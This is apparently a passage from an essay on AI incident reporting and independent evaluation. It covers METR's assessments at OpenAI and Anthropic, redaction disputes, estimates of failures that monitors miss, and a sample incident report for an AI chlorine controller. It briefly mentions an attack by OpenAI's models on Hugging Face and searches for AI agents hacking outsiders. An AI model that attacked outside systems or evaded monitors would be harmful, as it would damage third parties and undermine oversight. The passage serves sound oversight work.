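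The restriction on internal models matters because a model can cause an incident before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version could not have caught incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, because these incidents arose much earlier in development. An incident record that covered only released models would also miss them.

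The work closest to active surveillance is METR's planned assessment at OpenAI. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's description, which says METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its tests and monitors may have missed. (In reinforcement learning, developers train a model by rewarding the results they want.)

Comparing the two searches could also show roughly how many failures both missed. Suppose OpenAI's monitors found 40 failures and METR found 30, including 20 that the monitors also found. METR then found half of the monitors' 40. If it also found half of all failures, its 30 would be half of a total of about 60. Together the searches found 50, so both missed about 10. The true number missed would be higher if some failures were easy for both to find and others were hard for both. OpenAI could let METR publish these three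 counts without revealing how it trains its models.

So far, publication has been a bigger problem than access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still disclose the redactions and publish a disagreement with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

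The formal terms of a review are a poor guide to how much the public learns. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older rules that let Anthropic veto the whole review, but the company redacted nothing. The reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report, whereas the November team saw much more sensitive material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from an earlier exercise at four companies, also had no redactions important to its conclusions, apart from those it noted.

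Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators' verdicts are not enough because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. If experts disagree about what the evidence means, other people need to see that evidence. For incident reporting, a sensible compromise would let companies redact training methods but never the number of failures, the amount of use or the dates.

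Evaluators can also apply these standards to themselves. METR (2026) published two of its own security near misses, including the theft of a key that gave access to public AI models. It also searched its past evaluations for cases of AI agents hacking outsiders, and its initial scan found none.

Most developers of AI controllers will never have a team like METR's in their offices, but they can still test their own searches by planting known failures in the logs and counting how many the searches find.

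### A sample report

Suppose a company sells an AI controller that sets the chlorine dose at 600 small waterworks. At one of them, a chlorine sensor freezes at a low reading after cleaning. The controller keeps raising the dose until a fixed limiter cuts it back. No customer receives the water, and at first nobody notices. The report, with later additions, could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
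|---|---|
| What happened | The controller raised the chlorine dose to four times the target over 38 minutes, and the limiter then reduced it |
| Harm | None, but a repeat could make customers ill |
| Reporter | The developer; the waterworks filed a separate report with the same event number |
| Versions | Model 4.2, settings 17, control software 9.1, with a hash for each |
| Dates | Happened 3 March, noticed 9 March, reported 12 March, published 14 March |
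| What the system did wrong | Gave too much |
| What set it off | Sensor froze after cleaning |
| Where the fault was | Control software (changed from "unknown" on 20 March) |
| How the developer found it | Weekly search of the logs, which finds 15 of 20 planted failures |
| Logs | Sensor readings, model outputs and pump commands, kept for five years |
| Use from January to March | 150 site-years and 7,800 sensor cleanings |
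| Repair | Control software 9.2, installed at all 600 sites on 1 April |
| Failures linked to the repair | Nine needless shutdowns from April to June |

The dates show that detection took six days and reporting took three. The developer adds the usage figures and the repair's failures at the end of each quarter.

Suppose the database contains six reports of this failure from January to March, all involving the same versions. The rate is 6 / 150, or 40 per 1,000 site-years. If the failures were independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 15 to 87. The developer's search, which found all six, detects only 75% of planted failures, so the true number was probably closer to eight and the rate closer to 53.

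A waterworks can also use the number of sensor cleanings to estimate its own risk. Six failures in 7,800 cleanings is one failure per 1,300 cleanings. A site that cleans its sensor weekly should expect a recorded failure about once every 25 years, while a site that cleans it daily should expect one about every three and a half years.

From April to June, the new software also ran for 150 site-years, with no overdoses. By the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as 20 per 1,000 site-years. But the repair probably worked. If it had made no difference, each of the six overdoses would have been equally likely to fall in either quarter, and the chance that all six came before the repair would be one in 64.

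It also caused nine needless shutdowns, or 60 per 1,000 site-years, so failures became more frequent but less dangerous. A waterworks with a full storage tank can easily handle a short shutdown and should install the update. One without a tank might want to arrange a backup supply of chlorine first.
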